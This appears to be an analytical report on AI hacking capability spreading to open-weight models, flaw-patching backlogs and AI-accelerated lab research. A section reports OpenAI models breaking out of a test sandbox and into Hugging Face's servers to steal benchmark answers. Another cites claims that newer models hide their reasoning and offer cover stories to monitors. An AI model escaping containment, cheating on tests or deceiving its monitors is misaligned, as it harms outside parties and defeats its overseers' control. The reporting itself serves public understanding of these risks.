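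The models may still differ in ability despite their similar scores. If Mythos 5's true success rate on Doing Life were 40 per cent and K3.1 Pro's only 20 per cent, K3.1 Pro would still come out ahead in about one comparison in ten with samples this small. The nearly equal average steps make such a large difference less likely.

AISI counted four and a half months between the release of Mythos 5 in June and that of K3.1 Pro on 24 October, and concluded that the gap had "broadly held". The gap was nearly five months if measured to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights. Epoch AI had judged Mythos 5 only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so K3.1 Pro had probably reached Mythos Preview's level on this kind of attack too.

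The best closed models had meanwhile improved. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the hardest network in every attempt they completed, and had found routes the testers hadn't planted. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's tasks, so AISI did not have to modify or trick it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42, and that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos. The $42 seems to exclude failed attacks. If those cost the same as successful ones, each success on Doing Life, where three in ten attempts succeeded, would cost about $140. Failed attempts may cost more, since a model that gets stuck can use up its whole budget. The total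 would still be small compared with the ransoms of over $500,000 that the criminal in Anthropic's 2025 report demanded.

Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most people could download the model but not run it at home. They would have to rent computers or use a company that hosts it. A host could in principle watch for misuse, but an attacker could avoid that by renting bare machines. Smaller models reach similar capabilities later. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

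### What Chinese developers did about the risk

GLM-5.2 had come out with few precautions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the model refused none of the tasks it was given by SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks. The set included hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI called the model's safeguards mixed. They let it help with exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models' safeguards did, but it may have been harder to hijack than other Chinese models.

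Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3, whose announcement title mentioned "Emergent Cyber Capabilities". According to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it first offered the model as a service and held back the weights while it completed safety work. The weights were public by about mid-September, so the delay lasted a few weeks at most. It was a short staged release, like OpenAI's in 2019, and gave defenders a little extra time. Despite the safety work, Ament and colleagues got the model to produce Firefox exploits in October.

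Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro itself less capable of finding and exploiting security flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed this ability improving steadily as post-training increased. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks it rewarded the model for solving. It removed both from the training of the version it meant to publish, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

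Moonshot then compared the two versions on recently disclosed flaws in Linux and other software, with the usual protections switched on. Each version got the source code, a short hint and three attempts to run its own code. The version with the security data succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the one without it on 81.0 per cent.

Maier praises Moonshot for publishing such a comparison, which developers rarely do, but points out that 81 per cent is still high for a model that anyone can download. The reduction is also easy to make up for. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the published version would succeed about 42 per cent of the time on a single try. Allowing five tries instead of three would raise its success rate to about 94 per cent, above the unreduced version's. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so some would need more tries and others might stay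 out of reach. People with the weights can also train the model on their own security data.

AISI's result is consistent with Moonshot's account, because AISI tested attacks on networks while Moonshot measured exploits. Together they suggest that the model could still do most of an attacker's work without the security data. No outsider has tested the version that kept the data, so nobody knows whether it would have done better against AISI's networks.

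Moonshot defended the release by arguing that it added little marginal risk. It said that open weights should not push the limits of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It added that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

AISI's tests support the part about timing, because the model that K3.1 Pro matched dated from June. But the comparison leaves out safeguards. Fable 5's filters blocked most of the requests an attacker would make, and only vetted organisations had Mythos 5. For most attackers, the alternative to K3.1 Pro was therefore whatever they could get past Anthropic's filters, or GLM-5.3, whose weights they already had, rather than the full ability of a four-month-old model. The comparison with GLM-5.3 is more favourable to Moonshot, and it also shows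 how each open release makes the next one easier to justify.

The timing of outside tests was worse for K3.1 Pro than for K3 in July. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, when the company could still have changed its mind. K3.1 Pro was also available as a service for eleven days before its weights came out, but AISI didn't publish its results until 34 days after the weights were released.

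### Scoring the forecasts

Several people and organisations had said in 2026 how soon others would catch up. The table gives the position on 9 December.

| Who | When | Forecast | Dates it implies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logan Graham, Anthropic | 7 April | Other companies will release comparable models in six to eighteen months | 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2027 | Too slow: GPT-5.5 was close within a month |
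| Alex Stamos | April | Open-weight models will catch up in "bug finding" in about six months | About October 2026 | Plausible, but no public test settles it |
| Logan Graham | May | "Within a year, Mythos will probably look quite dumb" beside newer models | By May 2027 | On course: GPT-6 Astra solves Zero Energy, and Mythos 5 does not |
| Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic | 22 May | Models at the level of Mythos will be "widely available" in six to twelve months | 22 November 2026 to 22 May 2027 | Came true 18 days early, if K3.1 Pro counts |
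| Anthropic | 2 June | Many other companies will have models of this class within 6 to 12 months | 2 December 2026 to 2 June 2027 | Depends on "many" and "this class" |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Cited by AISI on 8 December | Open-weight models are likely to reach today's closed frontier in 2027 | By 31 December 2027 | Still open |

When a forecast was wrong, the capability spread sooner than predicted, which is more harmful for people planning defences than if it had spread later. Anyone who treated Graham's six months as a guaranteed minimum would have started preparing too late.

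Whether Stamos's forecast came true is uncertain because "bug finding" is hard to test. In October, GLM-5.3 was five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, but most of the benchmarks in that index measure exploit writing. Stamos's forecast covered only bug finding, which is easier, so the index may understate the forecast's accuracy.

Anthropic's forecast of 2 June is the hardest to score. It has a clear date, but "this class" could refer to several levels of ability, and the list of companies that qualify depends on which level is meant.

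| What "Mythos-class" might mean | Other developers known to qualify by December |
|---|---|
| Completes The Last Ones at least once | OpenAI, Moonshot |
| Scores at least as high as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index | OpenAI |
| Does as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's newer networks | Moonshot, and almost certainly OpenAI |
| Has general ability at the level of Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, Google, Moonshot |

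The last line interprets Anthropic's words broadly, since Anthropic was talking about hacking. But Anthropic also said that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements, so a company whose model is equally capable overall may well have that skill too. Mantell and Stewart report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index.

Lambert (2026) would also count Z.ai, writing in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". That is too strong, because the model fell slightly short on Epoch AI's index. By December, four other developers had such models on a generous count, and one or two on a strict count. Few people would call two "many", so on the strict count the forecast needs more companies to get there by June 2027. On the generous count, it has more or less come true, at the start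 of the period Anthropic gave.

The same problem affects the forecast by Cheng and colleagues. K3.1 Pro is as widely available as a model can be and matched Mythos 5 at attacking networks, but nobody has published its score on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had stood out most. If "the level of Mythos" includes writing browser exploits, there isn't enough evidence yet to judge the forecast.

Other warnings give no date. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. That was a sensible reading of the situation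 in June, but the warning as quoted describes a trend, so it can't be checked on a particular date.

Lambert argued in October that people who warned about open-weight models were in effect making "a falsifiable prediction" of unprecedented damage, and that they looked likely to be wrong. But the warnings Lambert later collected as examples were less definite. Anthropic had written in April that the fallout "could be severe", without giving a date or a measure of severity. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos would be a disaster in the hands of criminals or hostile states. His claim was about one model becoming available in April, before defenders had fixed anything, so the release of K3.1 Pro in November, after months of repairs, doesn't test it.

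The British forecast for 2027 could be much easier to judge, because AISI already has a suitable test. Martin quotes AISI as saying that "today's closed weight frontier" is likely to become available in open-weight models that year. If that frontier means the ability to break into Zero Energy, the forecast comes true when an open-weight model does so. A lag of 4 to 7 months from AISI's report of 1 December would put that between April and July 2027.

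## 2026: whether defenders used the time

As of April, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, according to Carlini and colleagues. By June, Anthropic and its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Outsiders can track repairs for only some of these, because companies often fix their own code without announcing it. Anthropic publishes counts for the open-source projects it scans itself.

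### How many flaws maintainers fixed

Anthropic had reported flaws in 281 open-source projects by 22 May, and in 680 by 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

April's figure was a share of all the candidates the model had found, some of which are false alarms. By that measure, fixes rose from 0.4 per cent in May to 1.7 per cent in November. Anthropic cautions that a released fix may not be widely installed.

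Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, counts only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), just 15 of them added since early September, and calls the result "a staggering failure". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that checked both sets of figures, explains the difference. Garrity counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number measures protection better, but it is still small.

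Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as evidence against the claims of danger. But many of those flaws already have fixes, and a successful repair programme would also produce a low rate of attacks.

Project Glasswing's members found far more flaws in their own software. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic said in October that members had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Of these and about 5,500 flaws from open-source scanning, more than 33,000 were rated high or critical. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some members had answered its survey. That would require the other members to have found at least four times as much in total as those that answered. The estimate may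 be too high, because members with good results may have been more likely to answer.

These are counts of flaws found, but there are signs that companies were fixing them too. Anthropic reported that by May the latest Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual. Business customers using Claude Security with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, had fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could move faster than open-source projects because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

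### Why checking and patching became the bottleneck

A model can search thousands of files for flaws in parallel, but people do most of the work that follows. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer then has to design, test and release a fix that doesn't break anything else, and users have to install it.

Anthropic hired six outside firms to check the candidate vulnerabilities. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 8 October 2026) reported over 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the rest may have been duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because of limited capacity.

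Faster checking would help less than these numbers suggest, because maintainers could not keep up with the reports they already had. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. The number of reported but unfixed flaws nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

In October, Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that sends reports without human review to projects that ask for them. This saves time for projects with staff to spare, but at other projects it shifts the checking onto the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

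Inflated severity ratings add to maintainers' work by making it harder to tell which report to read first. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. On 26 October curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws, blaming an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. People now have to file these reports publicly, so the team no longer has to keep minor flaws secret, but attackers can read about them too.

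KIberblick's publisher runs a small scanning project and says that maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings. The publisher checks and proves every finding before contacting a maintainer. The comparison with 5,087 reports across 680 projects is rough, because 120 reports across 15 projects are much easier to handle.

### How long the head start lasted

The useful part of the head start that Anthropic gave defenders is shorter than the lag before a comparable open-weight model:

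usable head start = lag − delay in getting access − time from discovery to installed patch

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The lag starts on 7 April, when Anthropic announced the model. It ends either on 28 August or on 4 November. The first date assumes that Z.ai kept to the two-week delay for GLM-5.3's weights reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The second is when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag is therefore 143 or 211 days, within the 4 to 7 months that AISI measured for earlier models.
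- The first Glasswing members had access immediately. The second group waited 56 days, until 2 June, and the wider group of vetted professionals waited 182 days, until 6 October.
- A fast repair takes 66 days: 7 to check the flaw, 14 to fix it and 45 for users to install the fix. A slow one takes 135 days, with 90 to release a fix and 45 to install it.
- Defenders start searching on the day they get access, and attackers have nothing comparable until the lag ends.

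| Access from | GLM-5.3, fast repair | GLM-5.3, slow repair | K3.1 Pro, fast repair | K3.1 Pro, slow repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 77 days | 8 days | 145 days | 76 days |
| 2 June | 21 days | −48 days | 89 days | 20 days |
| 6 October | −105 days | −174 days | −37 days | −106 days |

A positive number is how long a defender could keep searching and still have the fixes installed in time. A negative number means that even a flaw found on the first day would have been fixed too late. With fast repairs, the last day to find a flaw was 23 June if GLM-5.3 ended the head start and 30 August if K3.1 Pro did.

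Anthropic chose the earlier endpoint. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 29 September 2026) says that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The later endpoint is also defensible, because GLM-5.3 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index.

The fast repair time is probably too optimistic. The 14 days come from Anthropic's statement in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Maintainers had then fixed only 75 of the 530 such flaws Anthropic had reported, so if the average covers only finished repairs, it leaves out the slow ones. The 45 days for installation are a convention in disclosure policies, and many users take longer. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to Moody's, flaws already under attack typically take three months to patch. With 90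 days for installation instead of 45, the first members' head start over GLM-5.3 shrinks from 77 days to 32, and the second group has none.

Attackers also need time to learn a new model and choose targets. A large company that finds a flaw in a service it runs itself can install the fix the same day, which removes most of the repair time. The head start was therefore most useful to the kind of company Anthropic admitted first, and least useful for open-source software that users have to update themselves.

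### Fixes as clues for attackers

The calculation treats the repair time as safe until attackers get a comparable model. But a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and open-source projects often publish the changed code before the new version reaches users. Security researchers call this delay the "patch gap".

Epoch AI's Firefox test in October used this gap. GLM-5.3 built exploits for about $1,000 each and, with only the information public at the time, broke into all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, Ament and colleagues report. A user only had to load a malicious web page, and the fastest attack took 12 hours. None of the companies providing the model blocked the work.

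The $1,000 excludes most of what Epoch AI spent on the Firefox project, which cost over $100,000 including early tests and building a realistic environment. Published fixes alone did not give the model enough to attack the most recent versions, where it needed a second flaw that was not yet public. Epoch AI told Mozilla about that flaw, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. Attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, though Ament and colleagues think a better model or better prompts might succeed.

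Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If fixes become public evenly through the week and each goes into the next release, about five in seven are public for more than two days before release. The test gave GLM-5.3 at most two days per attack. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. That is harder for projects whose volunteers discuss and review every change in public. Keeping fixes private may not protect closed-source software for long either, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can learn from fixes to Windows without seeing the source code.

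Every fix by Glasswing's members protects people who update promptly but also gives attackers a clue to use against those who don't. Mantell and Stewart expect such attacks to increase as open-weight models improve. But Epoch AI does not claim that open-weight models favour attackers overall. Leaving the flaws unfixed would help only until an attacker found them independently.

### "Black October"

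In the second half of October, so many critical flaws became public that some people called the month "Black October". The best known was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Both had a severity rating of 9.2 out of 10 and could let an attacker run code on a server.

According to *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), the PHP developers planned to release the fixes on 22 October but moved the release to 21 October after word of the flaws got out. This happened partly because someone who seems not to have known about the embargo posted about the flaws on a forum. The PHP Foundation also blamed the security company Calif for leaking a video of the exploit and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early. Silcock reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws when the official fix came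 out.

GitLab, which many organisations use to store and manage their code, disclosed a flaw with the maximum severity rating of 10. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that it affected versions that organisations run on their own servers, going back 12 years, and could let someone without a password run code there. An attacker tried to exploit it on the server of Alpine Linux, an open-source operating system. According to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026), the project rebuilt the server and discovered that upgrading to the fixed version of GitLab had left the server vulnerable, because its separate copy of the programming language Ruby also had the flaw.

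Defenders' use of AI in PHP2Shell is well established. Calif, working in an OpenAI programme, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, each used leading AI models to find the flaws and build exploits. A human audit had found one of the two flaws in 2024, but the PHP developers left it unpatched because they could not agree on a fix and nobody could see how to exploit it. For that flaw, the models' most important contribution was therefore the exploit. Outside tests had also found that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in building exploits.

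The attackers could also have used AI, since GLM-5.3 was by then free to download. Silcock thinks people now point models at a program as soon as its developers announce a security fix. But the speed of an attack is weak evidence that AI was involved. Attackers exploited an earlier GitLab flaw a day after its disclosure in September (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*), but people were doing the same with simple flaws long before models could write exploits.

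The damage is also harder to establish than the number of flaws. PHP2Shell affected thousands of sites, including some run by Wikimedia, the British government and Japanese banks, and many operators shut down their servers. The shutdowns were costly, but they were partly a defence against break-ins, so they don't show how many break-ins occurred. Some sceptics think the danger was exaggerated, because AI-written exploits can rely on unrealistic conditions, such as a server that already runs files an attacker uploads.

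At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars. A theft of that size would be a serious harm, but cryptocurrency firms had suffered large thefts for years, and the timing alone does not show that AI was involved.

### Lambert's second look

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open AI models, had argued earlier in October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if someone had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. Lambert expected a clear increase in security incidents, but thought it would look like an existing problem speeding up. The main evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out.

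After PHP2Shell brought a stream of criticism, Lambert reviewed the claim on 30 October and largely stood by it, adding "but I'm nervous about it". Lambert conceded that "fine" had been too vague. Lambert had meant that the software industry would go through an expensive, difficult change in how it works while public infrastructure kept running. Lambert also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability.

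The review uses Epoch AI's Firefox test to argue that an exploit is only one step towards harm, because the attacker must still get people to visit the malicious page. That is true, but criminals have lured people to web pages for decades, so the exploit was probably the harder step.

Some critics replied that leading AI researchers had never predicted a "true disaster". Lambert answered that the impression the researchers' words left on the public and the government also mattered. That is a reasonable complaint about the debate, but whether a forecast was wrong depends only on what the forecaster actually predicted.

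Fasano and colleagues had reached a more worrying conclusion a month before the review. They judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious people could do, while also helping defenders. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Their finding is compatible with Lambert's, since attackers can gain an ability before anyone sees the harm. Victims may not notice a break-in for months, and spies have reason to stay hidden.

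Lambert's evidence covered about two months in which GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for hacking. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro five days after the review.

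## Autumn 2026: warnings about models kept inside the labs

Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it. OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger unreleased models, and outsiders knew little about them beyond what the companies said. Withholding a model stops outsiders from misusing it, but the developer still runs it, sometimes with fewer safeguards than a customer would face, and it can do harm if it escapes from a test.

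### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which a model writes exploits for known flaws. OpenAI (2026) said it wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it had reduced their refusals and left out the filters it uses for customers.

The test environment had no direct internet access. The models could only install software packages through a program called Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, exploited it, and moved from machine to machine in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with an internet connection. Then they guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to ExploitGym.

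Hugging Face's computers process the datasets that users upload. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in that process and let the models run their own code. The models took control of the machine, collected passwords and keys, and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. They got test solutions from the company's production database. OpenAI says they did all this to cheat on the test. They also used exposed passwords to get into four accounts on other services.

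The Hugging Face intrusion is better evidence of real hacking ability than a result on a cyber range, because Hugging Face was a working company with its own defences and the models did not have its source code. The company's monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and its staff shut the models out.

OpenAI later said that it had never intended to release the prototype, so a decision to withhold it from the public would have made no difference. Better isolation or closer monitoring during the test might have changed the outcome.

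### Who told the public

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It knew that an AI agent had carried out the attack but not whose, and it had reported the case to the police. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI also said its security team had noticed the activity but did not say when, so outsiders could not tell whether it knew before Hugging Face went public. Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack by the time the two teams made contact.

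Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident on 23 July, saying the company was still investigating. The following week Hugging Face published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed. Fortune noted that OpenAI's own update that day was seven bullet points long. The update included the news about the prototype, which OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted.

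OpenAI promised a full technical report and brought in METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems. The two organisations later found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected production, but METR had not verified this.

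The public learned of the breach quickly because the victim noticed it and chose to disclose it. If the models had broken into a company that didn't notice, only OpenAI could have reported the breach.

### Should some models stay inside for good?

On 24 November Axios published Mills (2026), *AI employees sound alarm*, which cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

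The sources gave two technical reasons. First, developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to get the reward, including by getting around safeguards. Second, researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch cheating, but the newest models write down less of their reasoning and sometimes, the sources said, produce a cover story for the people watching. All of the sources are anonymous. Their claim that the models are hard or impossible to contain in internal tests is consistent with the Hugging Face breach, but readers cannot tell how common such failures are.

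OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

The case for keeping a model internal is strongest when the concern is misuse. If the public can't use the model, criminals can't get past its filters and rivals can't train on its answers. The company can still share the work the model produces. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 150 years, and anyone can read the proof. Mills reports that some people want the companies to offer frontier intelligence this way, through products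 for science, mathematics and business.

Keeping a model internal helps much less if the fear is that nobody can control it. Inside a lab, the model may work close to the code and computers used to build its successor. Outside researchers can't test it, and defenders can't use it to prepare for the models that other developers will soon have. The company also gains a private advantage, which grows if the model is good at research. A permanent ban on release makes sense as a way to buy time for safety work, but someone who thinks the model is uncontrollable has more reason to oppose training or running it at all than to oppose releasing it.

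### A capability that outsiders can hardly see

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use AI in their own research. If AI makes that research much faster, new dangerous capabilities will arrive sooner. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that experts disagree about how much this matters. Some see a path to fully automated research that humans can no longer follow or control, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

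This ability is harder to test than hacking because the speed of research depends on a company's staff, computers and ideas as well as its models. The models that contribute most may also be ones the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but argues that this reading no longer works once the unreleased models are included.

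Bot Mutiny reports that METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. The staff held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not try the unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

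| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's general capability index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to messier work.

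Doubling the overall rate of progress would require researchers to speed up much more. Suppose that half of past progress came from better methods and half from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2). Improving methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour.

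Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar reasoning to estimate a speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Because researchers find the easy ideas first, Cotra raises the estimate for today to perhaps 10 times. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. Cotra's calculation rests on a very simple model and people judge their own productivity badly, so the agreement is weak support for either figure. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

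### What Anthropic redacted

The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could say that a redaction mattered but could not reveal what had been removed. The redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

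Anthropic said the research data could speed up other AI developers. This resembles the argument for withholding details of an unfixed software flaw, since publishing either could spread the danger. But a flaw stops being sensitive once users have installed the fix, and Anthropic had promised to publish the details of flaws by a deadline. It gave no date for the research data, which are also worth a great deal of money to a competitor, so readers can't tell how much of its motive was safety and how much was commercial.

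They have to trust METR instead, and they have some reasons to. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. It also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. But METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

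A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full text. White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify, but would not hand over the omitted material. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential access would largely address the concern about helping rivals, if the committee could keep the document secret.

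### When did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

Anthropic had already struggled to show that it was below such a threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the evidence did not support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields.

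In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It was less definite with METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

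METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the public wording hid how close the company thought it might be. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then.

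In early November Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Cotra read METR's results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The results support that reading but don't quite prove it, because METR compared recent progress with the average since March 2024, which included a slow stretch for Anthropic. The policy instead uses the fastest sustained earlier rate, and a faster baseline would give a smaller multiple. The policy also counts expected progress, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without settling this question.

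### Google's different answer

In October Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational effort.

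Both companies could be right about themselves. Writing code faster does little for progress if researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments, and the two labs may differ in how long they wait. But each company used its own index, so outsiders can't compare the two rates directly. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. That is hard to reconcile with the October report unless things had changed quickly or Kavukcuoglu was counting help that doesn't show up as a faster trend.

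### Two warnings about cryptography

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results found by an internal Claude model. Lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of finding particular points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers designed it to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption now in use. The US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattice cryptography.

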